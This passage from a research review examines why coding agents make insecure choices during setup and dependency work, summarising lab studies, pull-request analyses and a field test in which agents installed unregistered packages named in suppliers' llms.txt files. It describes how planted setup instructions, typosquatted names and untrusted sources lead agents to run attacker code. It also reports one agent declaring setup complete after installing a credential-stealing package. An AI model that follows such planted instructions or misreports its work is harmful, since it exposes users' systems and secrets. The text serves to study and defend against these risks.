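The experiments on surrounding code show that agents tend to imitate the code they read, but not where this tendency comes from. Pretraining could produce it without any insecure examples. Files in the same project tend to resemble one another, so a model predicts the next line better if it expects the rest of the project to look like what it has already seen. A model pretrained only on secure code could learn this and then, in the first insecure project it worked on, leave out a check that the existing code also leaves out. Post-training could strengthen the tendency by rewarding changes that fit the existing code.

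A general tendency to follow examples explains both why an agent writes insecure code and why its code becomes safer when the code next to it is safe. A specific habit of leaving out checks would explain only the insecure code.

Evidence of an inherited habit has to come from agents working without example code to follow, as they did in some of the web application tests. In those tests, a reminder about security still improved the agents' scores substantially, so some of the applications they wrote without the reminder must have had avoidable flaws that they could not have copied from the project. The agents may have learned these flaws from human code in pretraining, which the filtering experiment by Improta and colleagues makes plausible. But they may also have treated the request as a complete list of requirements, as the students in the password-storage study did when nobody asked them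 for security.

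## Laboratory tests of what agents check before they install and run

In three laboratory studies, researchers gave agents software to set up and recorded the commands they ran. The studies show which checks agents skip and whether they skip the same ones across models, projects and harnesses, as they might if the habit were stored in the weights. Because none of the studies changed a model's training data, they can't show why agents skip those checks.

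### Insecure steps on ordinary setup tasks

Kozak and colleagues ran an open-source agent, OpenHands, on 93 tasks from the benchmark in *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. The agent could take up to 100 steps per task and received no security instructions beyond OpenHands' default prompt. They repeated the tasks with five models and examined 12,462 steps. About 21% of the runs contained at least one insecure step.

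| Model | Runs with an insecure step | Insecure steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 93 (16.1%) | 34 of 1,784 (1.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 of 92 (17.4%) | 21 of 2,342 (0.9%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 38 of 1,236 (3.1%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 of 92 (22.8%) | 62 of 3,185 (1.9%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25 of 93 (26.9%) | 73 of 3,915 (1.9%) |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the largest share of runs with an insecure step, but its rate per step was almost the same as GPT-4o's. It took more than twice as many steps per run, so it had more opportunities to do something insecure. The gap between 15 and 25 runs could also be due to chance. All five models date from August 2024 to May 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so these rates are weak evidence about agents in use today.

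More than half of each model's insecure steps exposed a password or other secret. In a typical case, the agent created a database user and typed the new password into the command, where other programs on the machine could read it. Overly open file permissions were the second most common problem. Running scripts from the web without reading them, the clearest case of using unvetted code, made up less than a tenth of each model's insecure steps (five of 73 for Claude 4 Sonnet).

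Some of the insecure steps posed little danger. In one, the agent turned off the identity check on a remote connection, but the address was 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to connect to itself. In another, the exposed password was `benchmark_pass` and the username was `benchmark_user`, so the password probably protected nothing outside the test.

The 21% figure does not measure how often agents ran unvetted code. GPT-4o labelled each step as secure or insecure after reading the task and the agent's reasoning, and the researchers told it to treat ordinary package installations as secure unless they introduced an explicit vulnerability. They also told it to accept actions that followed the user's instructions and to choose "secure" when unsure. An agent could therefore install many packages without checking any of them and have no step labelled insecure.

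Even by this definition, the true rate is probably higher. In a sample of 500 hand-labelled steps, GPT-4o found only 11 of the 18 insecure ones, though it flagged no secure ones by mistake. The researchers had used the same 500 steps to tune its instructions, so it may have been less accurate on the rest.

With every model, runs that contained an insecure step succeeded less often than runs without one. With GPT-4.1, 31.2% of runs with an insecure step succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. These results give no sign that insecure shortcuts helped agents finish. They don't show that caution helps either, because a hard task tends to take more steps, which makes both failure and an insecure step more likely.

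In 57% of the runs with an insecure step, the first such step came in the second half. Kozak and colleagues suggest that agents become less aware of security as a task goes on. A simpler explanation is that agents start by reading files, where there is little to get wrong, and later create users and change permissions.

### Whether agents look at provenance signals

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents look at provenance signals before installing software, a check that Kozak and colleagues did not count. Shan preregistered the design and planned analysis eight days before the first trial. The study used six projects drawn at random from a list of 87 in supercomputing and quantum computing. In each trial, an agent received a copy of one project and a request to install it.

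The copies differed in the provenance signals Shan had added. These included signed releases, build attestations (signed records of how a file was built), software bills of materials (lists of a program's components), and channel declarations (lists of the project's official websites and accounts).

| What the copy contained | Trials | Agent opened a signal first |
|---|---|---|
| No added signal | 384 | 0 |
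| Software bill of materials | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong signer | 192 | 1 |
| Build attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Build attestation, wrong signer | 192 | 0 |
| Channel declaration | 192 | 2 |
| All four signals, valid | 192 | 0 |
| Conflicting information about the project | 192 | 1 |

The wrong-signer copies carried a signature from someone the project had not named, as a forged or hijacked release might. The last kind of copy reproduced inconsistencies that Shan had found in the projects' own files, such as an outdated archive record.

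Shan scored the trials from logs of the files each agent opened and the commands it ran, not from what the agent said it had done. Opening a signature file counted as opening a signal, but only running a command to verify it counted as checking. Agents opened a signal first in 9 of the 1,920 trials and never ran a verification command, so they had no way to tell a valid signature from a wrong one.

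Agents rarely opened the signal files in copies that had them (8 of 1,344). The planned comparison with copies without added signals (0 of 384) found no significant difference (p = 0.50), but it adds little because those copies had no signal files to open.

Even those nine trials may overstate how often agents were being careful. In three of them, the agent opened a signal but then ran out of turns or produced unreadable output without installing anything. At least seven of the nine involved the same project, faasm, which lacks the usual Python installation files. An agent probably had to search that project more thoroughly to learn how to install it, and may have come across the signals while searching.

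All nine trials in which an agent opened a signal before installing used Claude Sonnet 5, which did so in 2.5% of its 360 trials. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never did so in 360 trials, and Qwen2.5-Coder never did so in 1,200. Qwen, a small model running on a laptop-class computer, usually finished in two turns, so it had barely looked at the project. Because Qwen accounted for most of the trials, the overall rate of 0.5% depends heavily on how many trials Shan gave each model.

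### The scripted approval step and the frontier models

Shan ran every model in two harnesses, one that ran the agent's commands immediately and one that asked for approval before each command. A script, not a person, granted all 4,498 requests. Agents opened a signal first in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it. Having to ask therefore did not make them look more often, though the rates were too low to reveal a modest effect in either direction.

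Because the script grants every request, it also could not show what happens when a person refuses or interrupts the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers' practices with coding agents, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

A smaller test of three frontier models used only copies with no added signal or all four. Kimi K2.6 opened a signal before installing in 1 of 72 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in none of 72, and Claude Fable 5 in none of 50. Fable's trials stopped early because the study reached its $100 spending limit. The reported costs suggest that only about 21 of them used a copy with signals, too few to rule out a 10% rate of opening one. Fable declined to install the software in 6 of its 50 trials, compared with 4 of 360 for Sonnet 5. Shan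 counted a refusal without opening a signal as caution, not verification.

### How far the provenance results generalise

The study covered six research projects, and agents might act differently with mainstream packages. The agents also installed each project from a local copy the user supplied, so they did not have to choose a download source. The signature covered an archive of the source code, but the agents installed from an unpacked copy that also contained the public key. Anyone able to alter that copy could have replaced the key. A successful check would therefore have given the agent little evidence about the files it was installing, and a careful developer might also have skipped it.

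Agents had no network access, so they could not compare the key with the project's website or consult a public log of signatures. They also could not download missing dependencies, which is the main reason 1,214 of the 1,779 installation commands failed. Shan scored the decision to run the command, so these failures did not directly affect the main result. Sonnet 5 hit the turn limit or produced unreadable output in 156 of its 360 trials, which suggests that the harnesses suited it poorly.

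None of the 2,114 completed trials contained an attempt to check a signature, which is good evidence that agents do not do this on their own initiative. The results are much weaker evidence that agents check nothing, because Shan's main measure did not count other precautions, such as reading the installation script.

### Unsafe dependencies in setup documents

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents noticed signs of danger in the project itself. They gave agents small working projects whose setup documents or code directed them to an unsafe package. The request was to install all the dependencies and confirm that the program loaded, and it did not mention security. The runs took place in June 2026 with nine pairings of model and harness:

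- Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code
- Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 in Copilot CLI
- GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI
- Cursor's agent, which chooses a model automatically

An agent counted as catching the danger only if it avoided or reported it before installing anything unsafe. A later warning counted as a failure, because a malicious package can run its code during installation. The table shows the combined results for all nine pairings.

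| Danger | Caught |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling in the project's configuration file | 270 of 270 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Name that usually differs only in a hyphen or dot | 217 of 270 |
| Different package names in two files | 90 of 90 |
| Hundreds of misspellings in one list | 44 of 90 |
| Private source that also offers a fake copy of a public package | 55 of 90 |
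| Untrusted source at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted source named only inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 |
| Untrusted source on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Build settings that redirect downloads | 30 of 90 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| Package suggested by an error message | 90 of 90 |

Agents were much better at noticing a wrong name than a wrong source. More than half of the failures on names that differed only slightly came from Cursor, which installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs. In the scenario with hundreds of misspellings, some pairings caught the danger in every run and others in none.

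Bagmar and Saraf suggest that training data explains why agents treat package names and download sources differently. Security advisories often discuss misspelt package names, whereas many legitimate projects routinely add download sources. If they are right, agents have inherited people's warnings about names as well as their habit of accepting extra sources. Nobody has tested this by changing the training data.

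Agents might also correct a misspelling without considering security. The correct name of a popular package appears far more often in training data than any misspelling, so a model may write it because it is the more likely name. In a smaller test with Rust packages, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected a misspelt name only after the build failed because no such package existed. The misspelt names in the main Python tests were not in the registry either, so an agent that looked one up would have found nothing. An attacker's package would have a registry entry, which might make the wrong name look legitimate.

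The results for sources were more mixed than the paper's summary, which says that agents missed them "almost everywhere". Every pairing that used Claude Code or Copilot CLI avoided the fake copy of a public package in all ten runs, while the Codex and Cursor pairings avoided it in 5 of 40 runs. Some of these successes may have been accidental, because agents sometimes installed packages with separate commands to prevent version conflicts, and this also kept out the fake package.

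Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was the only pairing that caught the untrusted source on the same machine in every run. It downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords and keys. Sonnet 4.6 installed the same package in one of its failed runs and reported that the setup was complete. Opus's behaviour shows that an agent can read a dependency's code before using it without prompting, which most developers in the earlier surveys did not do regularly.

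The researchers tested each source danger in a single project, which they ran ten times with each pairing. Ten identical outcomes show that a pairing responds consistently to that project, but a different web address or package might change the result. The agents raised no false alarms in projects with no planted danger, but the researchers ran only a few such projects.

### Vulnerable versions and warnings after installation

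The clearest failure was installing versions with known vulnerabilities. In tests on ten popular packages, every pairing installed the vulnerable version in all 30 of its runs, even though the models could describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly.

The scoring was strict, however. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The project had specified that version, the user had asked for everything on the list, and a different version might have broken the program. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that such a flaw does no harm until the program runs the affected code. A careful colleague would arguably also have installed the package and then warned the user. The other seven pairings never mentioned the problem, which is harder to defend.

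In a further experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were asked to create a new project and install a specific vulnerable version of a package. With Python and Rust packages, neither model gave a warning in any of 20 cases. With JavaScript packages, where npm prints a security report after installing, Opus passed the warning on in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in only one. Opus may have given no warning about the Python packages because the vulnerabilities came from a 2026 list and were missing from its training data. Missing training data does not explain why GPT-5.5 left out the npm warnings, which were already in its context.

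### The same model in different harnesses

Two of the models ran in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, so Bagmar and Saraf could compare harnesses without changing the model or the project. The table shows how often each model caught the danger in each harness.

| Danger | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different name | 30/30 | 30/30 | 19/30 | 25/30 |
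| Misspelling with explanation | 30/30 | 30/30 | 18/30 | 30/30 |
| Source on the same machine | 10/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Source at a public address | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Source inside the dependency list | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Redirected downloads | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Vulnerable version | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

When the source was on the same machine, Opus caught the danger in 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI, compared with all 10 in Claude Code (p = 0.0001). Neither harness was safer overall. Sonnet never caught the source at a public address in Claude Code but always did in Copilot CLI, and the reverse was true of redirected downloads.

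Developers often run a local copy of a package registry, so an agent that refuses a source on the same machine is not clearly right to do so. Bagmar and Saraf left this scenario out of a later test for that reason. This objection does not apply to Sonnet's results with the public address, where the difference between harnesses was even larger.

The researchers think Opus did better because Claude Code previews commands, which gives the model a moment to act on its reasoning. They did not test this separately, and the runs were non-interactive, so no person was there to read the preview. The two products also differ in their instructions and tools. Shan tested an approval step separately and found no benefit, although almost no agent in that study looked at the signals in either harness.

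Sonnet's results with names have a more specific explanation. In Claude Code it tended to run the installation command from the README as written, whereas in Copilot CLI it first rewrote the project's dependency file. When the model writes out a list of packages, it can replace a misspelled name with the usual one. A harness could therefore make an agent safer by changing the agent's workflow, without making it more suspicious.

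Harnesses also affect how well agents code, but the size of the effect differs greatly between studies. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how a harness shortened old output and responded when the agent was stuck. With little room in the prompt, the agent then solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of harness changed the success rate by at most 8 percentage points. Both studies measured coding skill, so they cannot show how much a harness usually changes security.

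In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, a user asked an agent to let anyone with a link download files that had previously required a login. The agent noted in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data, and it considered pausing. The paper concludes that instructions to keep working from the harness, the software that runs the model, can override an agent's decision to stop. In such cases, the harness makes the agent less likely to act on a danger it has recognised.

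Sonnet refused a source in one harness and installed from it in the other. The harness does not change the model's weights, so training data alone cannot explain the difference. The result is still consistent with the inheritance hypothesis if models learned both careful and careless habits from people and the harness makes one more likely. In that case, a test in a single harness cannot show which habit a model has inherited.

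The results for vulnerable versions fit the idea of a stable habit better, because no pairing refused them in any harness, but they do not show that the habit came from humans. None of the harnesses looked versions up, and the user had asked for all the listed dependencies, so an agent that only followed instructions would also have accepted them.

### Comparison with human developers

Agents resemble people most closely in skipping signature checks. The practitioners interviewed in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* rarely verified signatures on outside dependencies, and they often skipped verification inside their own organisations too. Only four of the 18 described rigorous checks of signatures on source code before building it. One said that everyone on the team signed their code changes but that "we don't really verify it".

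However, many of these practitioners used other safeguards, such as scanning packages for vulnerabilities, rebuilding them from source or keeping approved copies on an internal server. An agent that skips signature checks and uses none of these safeguards shares only part of their behaviour. The practitioners were also mostly experts in software security, so they don't represent the average developer well.

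Training data may also contain few examples of verification. Shan cites an earlier check of 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects, in which two published signed releases, one had a build attestation and none published a software bill of materials. Text about such projects would include many installation commands and very few signature checks. A model trained on it could learn to skip verification, even though the people who wrote those commands had no signature to verify.

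Agents may be better than people at catching misspelt package names. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of misspelt packages, reports replies from three maintainers whose JavaScript packages depended on `loadsh`. All three had meant to use `lodash` and had published without noticing the mistake. In the comparable test with configuration files, the agents caught every misspelling. But the study omits maintainers who noticed such a mistake before publishing, so it cannot provide a human error rate.

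Tschacher's experiment with misspelt packages is not a fair comparison either, because it mainly caught people who mistyped a name, while Bagmar and Saraf's agents read a name that someone else had misspelt. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) notes that people can also copy a wrong name from a tutorial, which is closer to what the agents faced, but Tschacher did not count those cases separately.

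There is no comparable figure for people when it comes to untrusted sources. *How pip users think about security* reports that most of the pip project's 164 research participants thought about the security of what they installed. Some tried to verify it and gave up, and those without training in software development did not know where to start. These self-reports do not show how many participants would have noticed an unfamiliar download address.

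No published study seems to have tested what human developers check when doing any of these three sets of tasks. Bagmar and Saraf state that they had no controlled human baseline. Arora and colleagues compared agents with "optimal human behavior" on the setup tasks and judged 38–89% of the agents' actions unnecessary, but this measures efficiency, and ordinary developers do not behave optimally.

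A matched test of developers and agents is feasible. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) used the same challenges and points system to score agents as an earlier study had used for people doing reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Researchers could similarly give developers the projects that Bagmar and Saraf used and record what the developers look at before installing. For a fair comparison, the developers would have to believe they were doing ordinary setup work, because people who know they are in a security study are likely to check more than usual.

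## Records of agents at work in real projects and networks

The laboratory studies of installation had no human comparison group, but public software projects contain work by both people and agents. Much of this work arrives as pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can discuss, merge or reject. Researchers have counted the unsafe choices in these pull requests, and one security firm has recorded agents installing its test packages inside companies.

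### What a pull request records

GitHub records the lines that each pull request adds and removes, its date, and the account that opened it. A project usually lists its dependencies in a file called a manifest, so choosing a dependency leaves a line there, such as `"lodash": "~4.17.21"` in a JavaScript project. Researchers can look up that version in a vulnerability database and count only the flaws that were public before the pull request.

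Pull requests are much better evidence of what agents choose than of what they check, because they don't include the commands the agent ran. An agent may have read a package's registry page without leaving a trace in the change, or picked a safe version by luck.

Three recent studies use AIDev, a collection of almost a million pull requests by five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Its most detailed subset covers 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 GitHub projects with over 100 stars each. These pull requests date from November 2025 or earlier, so they come from older agents than those now in use.

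### Known vulnerabilities in chosen versions

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared these pull requests with 6,618 by people in the same collection. They found 117,062 dependency changes, 53,277 of them by agents. For each package added or moved to a different version, they checked whether the new version had a vulnerability that was already public.

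| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a patched version already available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

A version chosen by an agent was thus about one and a half times as likely to have a known vulnerability as one chosen by a person. But people introduced more vulnerable versions per pull request, about ten for every 100 compared with fewer than three for agents, because their pull requests contained an average of 9.6 dependency changes and agents' only 1.6. The rate per choice is the better measure of how well each group selects versions, but the sixfold difference in the number of changes suggests that the two groups were doing different work.

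One pull request can change many dependencies at once, so the choices were not independent, and a few very large pull requests could have shifted either rate. If the choices had been independent, the difference in rates would be too large to be chance.

The versions agents chose had critical vulnerabilities at about the same rate as those people chose. The agents' 924 vulnerable versions had 2,418 known vulnerabilities, of which 290 were critical. The people's 659 had 1,309, of which 305 were critical. That is 7.7 critical vulnerabilities per 1,000 versions chosen for agents and 7.6 for people. The agents' additional vulnerabilities had lower ratings.

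The vulnerable library versions that agents chose were harder to fix than those people chose. They needed a major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, almost three times as often. Such an upgrade may change how the library works and force developers to rewrite code that uses it. The difference suggests that agents' choices tended to be further out of date, which would fit the preference for old library versions that models have shown in tests. However, some agents may have been working in older projects that could not use the newer release, and the study did not separate these cases.

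Singla and colleagues also subtracted the number of vulnerable versions each group introduced from the number of its changes that fixed a vulnerability. The result was −98 for agents and +1,316 for people, and they describe the agents' security impact as "net-negative". This measure depends heavily on who was assigned to fix vulnerabilities. A maintainer who opens a pull request to replace vulnerable packages will add many fixes to the total, while an agent asked for a new feature may have no reason to touch those packages. Agents changed version numbers more often than people did, in 25.5% of their dependency changes compared with 15.8%, but fewer of their changes removed a vulnerability.

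### New dependencies and version constraints

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of agents from much of the same data. Twist and Zhang examined 26,760 agent pull requests in four languages and found that only 345 of them (1.3%) added a new dependency. Of the 2,128 dependencies these added, 75% had a version constraint, which states which versions the project accepts. They contrast this with earlier research in which chat models mentioned a version in about 9% of discussions of libraries, though they accept that the two figures are not directly comparable.

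Specifying a version is a weak sign of care. The study counted constraints as loose as `pandas<2.0`, which accepts every release before 2.0, including vulnerable ones, and an exact version can be vulnerable too. Package tools also account for some of the constraints. Every new dependency in Go and TypeScript had a version, but Go's manifest requires one, and npm normally adds one to the manifest when it installs a package. In Python, 82.5% of new dependencies had a version, compared with 46.9% in C#, where projects can keep versions in a separate central file that the study did not examine.

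Twist and Zhang call the agents' reluctance to add dependencies "conservative", but they had no human pull requests for comparison. They suggest that agents may avoid new packages because they have trouble installing them.

It is also unclear how often agents add dependencies. According to Singla and colleagues, about 24,000 of the agents' dependency changes (45%) were additions, eleven times the number that Twist and Zhang found. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but the four that Twist and Zhang covered account for about four fifths of the agent pull requests, so the extra languages are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

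The two teams probably counted different things. Singla and colleagues treated each change in a manifest as a decision, so a package that an agent moved from one file to another could count as both a removal and an addition. Twist and Zhang may have missed many additions. They found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, and those nine added 95 packages, an average of more than ten each. This would fit a program that detected whole new manifests but often missed single lines added to existing ones. They checked samples of its output by hand, but acknowledge that it may miss cases because it processed only fragments of each file. The 1.3% figure is therefore probably a low estimate.

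### Leaked credentials and other weaknesses

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) looked for a wider range of problems in 4,022 of AIDev's agent pull requests. They used a language model and manual analysis to find "security smells", which are signs of a possible weakness that an attacker might be able to exploit. At least one appeared in 38.9% of the pull requests. The study focused on changes to sensitive files, so the rate across all agent pull requests may well be lower.

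Supply-chain integrity problems made up 82.3% of the smells. These typically include dependencies with no fixed version, which let a project download a newer release that nobody on the team has examined. The finding is compatible with the 75% that Twist and Zhang report, because a constraint such as `>=1.0` counts as giving a version but does not fix one.

Passwords and access keys written into the code accounted for nearly all the critical smells. In these pull requests, all of which agents had worked on, people rather than agents introduced 67.6% of the genuine secrets that leaked. The paper's abstract gives no rate for pull requests written without agents, so the 38.9% is not evidence that agents are more careless than developers. The 67.6% is not evidence that they are less careless either, because an agent can leak only the credentials it has access to, and people usually have access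 to more.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, compares agents' commits (saved sets of changes) with people's. Commits that agents wrote almost entirely introduced vulnerabilities flagged by Semgrep at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. Joint commits therefore introduced these vulnerabilities at only about 1.2 times the rate of purely human ones.

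This might mean that people catch many of an agent's mistakes when they take part in the work. But users also choose which jobs to hand over completely. Someone who lets an agent write a whole prototype may not care much about its security, and may take over when the code handles payments. Either effect could explain the gap between 3.8 and 1.2.

### Different tasks, human review and hidden AI use

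Singla and colleagues state that they do not know whether the people and agents in their data had the same tasks, and they present the human figures only as context. The problem is easier to see if the overall rate is split up by type of task:

overall rate = Σ (share of choices made in task t) × (rate of vulnerable choices in task t)

Differences in tasks could explain all of the gap between agents and people in the study, some of it or none, or could even hide a larger one. Nobody has published how each group's choices were divided among types of task. As a made-up example, suppose that 3% of the versions chosen while building new features are vulnerable and 1% of those chosen during routine maintenance, whether an agent or a person chooses them. If new features accounted for 73% of agents' choices and 32% of people's, the overall rates would be 2.46% for agents and 1.64% for people. These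 match the study's rates, even though agents and people in the example are equally careful at each task.

Human review also changes what appears in the record. A person usually gives the agent its task, may correct the result before submitting it, and may ask for further changes afterwards. In *SWE-chat*, about 60% of what the agents produced ended up in commits. The other 40% presumably included some unsafe choices that users noticed, which would make agents look more careful in the public record than they were. People discard their own early mistakes too, but usually without leaving a log, so the same correction can't be applied to human and agent code.

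Sakib and colleagues found that 81.1% of the leaked secrets escaped both automatic and human review before the changes were merged into the project. Users can also introduce problems as well as remove them, for instance by asking the agent to use an outdated version.

Maintainers reject some pull requests, so counts of pull requests overstate what reaches finished software. Twist and Zhang report that maintainers merged 57.4% of the agent pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 72.5% of all those in the study. Maintainers may have had reasons other than the packages for rejecting them, since many of the additions came in pull requests that set up whole new projects.

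The label "human" is unreliable too. A developer can paste in code from an AI assistant, or run an agent privately, and open the pull request under their own name. If 30% of the choices labeled human had come from agents with the same 2.46% rate, the rate for the remaining choices would be about 1.3% instead of 1.64%, and the true gap would be wider than the published one. People's work can also be attributed to agents. Sakib and colleagues traced most of the leaked secrets in agents' pull requests to people.

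### Agents that installed unclaimed packages

Records from company networks come closer to showing what agents do, because they capture the installation itself. The best recent example involves `llms.txt`, a file that a website can publish to help language models and agents navigate it. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). The file summarizes the site briefly and links to its important pages. On software product websites, it often also contains installation commands.

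Alon Hertz, a researcher at Pandex, searched 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 120 of the 8,265 files Hertz found named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. These files contained 227 installation commands. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives slightly different totals of 8,565 files and 237 references.

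Hertz registered some of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages under them. When installed, each package sent him a message naming the program that had started the installation. Tom's Hardware puts the first message four minutes after the packages went live. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that a message came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour and that a few dozen more followed. The logs showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes (an agent from Nous Research) had started installations.

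Hertz's test is much better evidence about agents than a count of downloads because its reports identify the program that started each installation. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* summarises an earlier test in which Bar Lanyado registered `huggingface-cli`, a package name that language models had repeatedly invented. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, but that total could include downloads by people, agents and automated systems that copy or scan new packages. Scanners might also account for some of the earliest contacts in Hertz's test, though not for installations that a coding agent started.

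Hertz's test shows that agents in large companies will install a newly registered package because of instructions on a website, but not how often this happens. The published accounts don't include how many agents read the same files and declined to install anything, or how many people followed the same instructions. The log also records which program ran the command, but not whether a person had approved it.

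A careful developer might not have done better. The supplier's website gave the instructions and the package name, and the download came from the usual public registry. Checking the name against the official documentation is normally good advice, but here it would have made the package look safe. Checking the registry page would have been more useful, since the package was new and had no earlier releases. Opening the package would have revealed the code that contacted Hertz.

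Tom's Hardware reports that the Pandex team found one case where someone had already used the same trick to distribute real malware.

### Where the wrong names came from

Some of the names in Hertz's test were ordinary human mistakes. Tom's Hardware lists typos, packages that had moved or disappeared, and packages not yet published. TechRadar adds that a language model may have invented some while writing the documentation, but neither outlet reports how many.

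Website owners may also publish these files without reading them. Common Crawl examined 584,107 `llms.txt` files from across the web and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. A plugin can list a site's pages without using a language model, and Hertz's large companies may prepare their files differently. Still, an agent that follows a command in such a file may be acting on text that no person wrote or checked.

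In *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, the security company Aikido describes a mistake that appears to have come from a model. Skills are files of instructions that users give to agents, and several of them contained the same `npx` command. The `npx` tool downloads a JavaScript package and runs it in one step, but the package named in the command did not exist until the article's author claimed its name. Developers had copied the files from one another without reviewing them. The command spread widely but reached no major projects.

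Human carelessness contributed to this case. Developers passed on instructions they had not read, and Aikido observes that most people press `y` when `npx` asks to install something. The agent only had to follow the file, which it could do without any inherited habit.

### Low rates and missing checks

A pull request can include a vulnerable package version for several reasons. The agent may have remembered an old release from its training data, copied the version from another manifest in the project, or used the one the user asked for. It may also have kept an old release on purpose because a newer one would have broken the program. The manifest line is the same in every case, so it doesn't show the cause. Hertz's logs have a similar limit, because they record which program installed a package but not why the model decided to install it.

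The 2.46% rate could also give the impression that agents usually check versions for vulnerabilities. In controlled installation trials, by contrast, every agent installed the vulnerable version every time. The two results are compatible because they measure different things:

rate of vulnerable choices = how often a vulnerable version comes up × how often the agent accepts it

The trials presented the agent with a vulnerable version in every run, so they measured only how often agents accept one. The rate in public pull requests also depends on how often a vulnerable version comes up. The agents' rate of 2.46% could mean that one came up in 2.46% of choices and agents accepted it every time, or that one came up in 24.6% of choices and agents rejected it nine times out of ten. Pull requests do not record the options that either group turned down, so the human rate of 1.64% is ambiguous in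 the same way.

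## How inheritance could be measured

Because records of finished work rarely show why an agent made an unsafe choice, finding the cause takes experiments.

### What each explanation predicts

Each of the five explanations predicts that a different change would make an agent run `curl <address> | sh` less often while setting up a project.

| Explanation | The agent should run the command less often if |
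|---|---|
| Inheritance | its training data contains fewer human examples of the command |
| Imitation from context | the setup guide gives a safer command |
| Rewards in training | reinforcement learning rewards careful runs, or developers leave that stage out |
| The harness | the harness checks downloads or asks a person first |
| Acceptable risk | the agent knows that the machine holds something valuable |

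Several causes may act together, so researchers also need to test the changes in combination. If the agent stops using the command only when it is missing from both the training data and the guide, either source alone was enough to cause the behavior.

### Filtering the corpus and retraining

The most direct test of inheritance is to pretrain two models on the same data, but remove examples of people running scripts they haven't read from one model's copy. If both models ran unread scripts equally often, that would count against inheritance. A third model, pretrained with the same amount of unrelated text removed instead, would show whether losing data changes behaviour by itself.

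Removing everything that could teach the habit is the hard part. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on grammar and facts in *Under the Influence*, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, they removed every sentence in which their filter found a given construction, such as "the boy hurt himself", and retrained. At the two largest training sizes, the retrained models did no better than chance on three of the four constructions.

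Facts were harder to remove. The researchers deleted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. On facts that the Wikipedia training text supported well, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some wordings, and the models may have guessed some answers from related text. Similarly, a model that never saw `curl <address> | sh` could learn the habit from `wget -O- <address> | bash`, which does the same thing with different programs. If so, filtering out only the first command would make inheritance look weaker than it is.

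Researchers should also filter human text and logs of earlier agents separately. If removing only the agent logs makes the habit disappear, the model learned it from other models, and researchers would have to repeat the test on those models to find out whether the habit originally came from people.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

A pretrained model does not reliably carry out requests before post-training, so researchers can instead give it the first half of an installation log and compare the probability that it pipes the downloaded script straight into a shell with the probability that it saves the script and reads it. Repeating this test after each stage of training would show when the habit appears. If the unsafe continuation is unlikely after pretraining and becomes likely during reinforcement learning, that is evidence that the habit came from the rewards rather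 than from pretraining.

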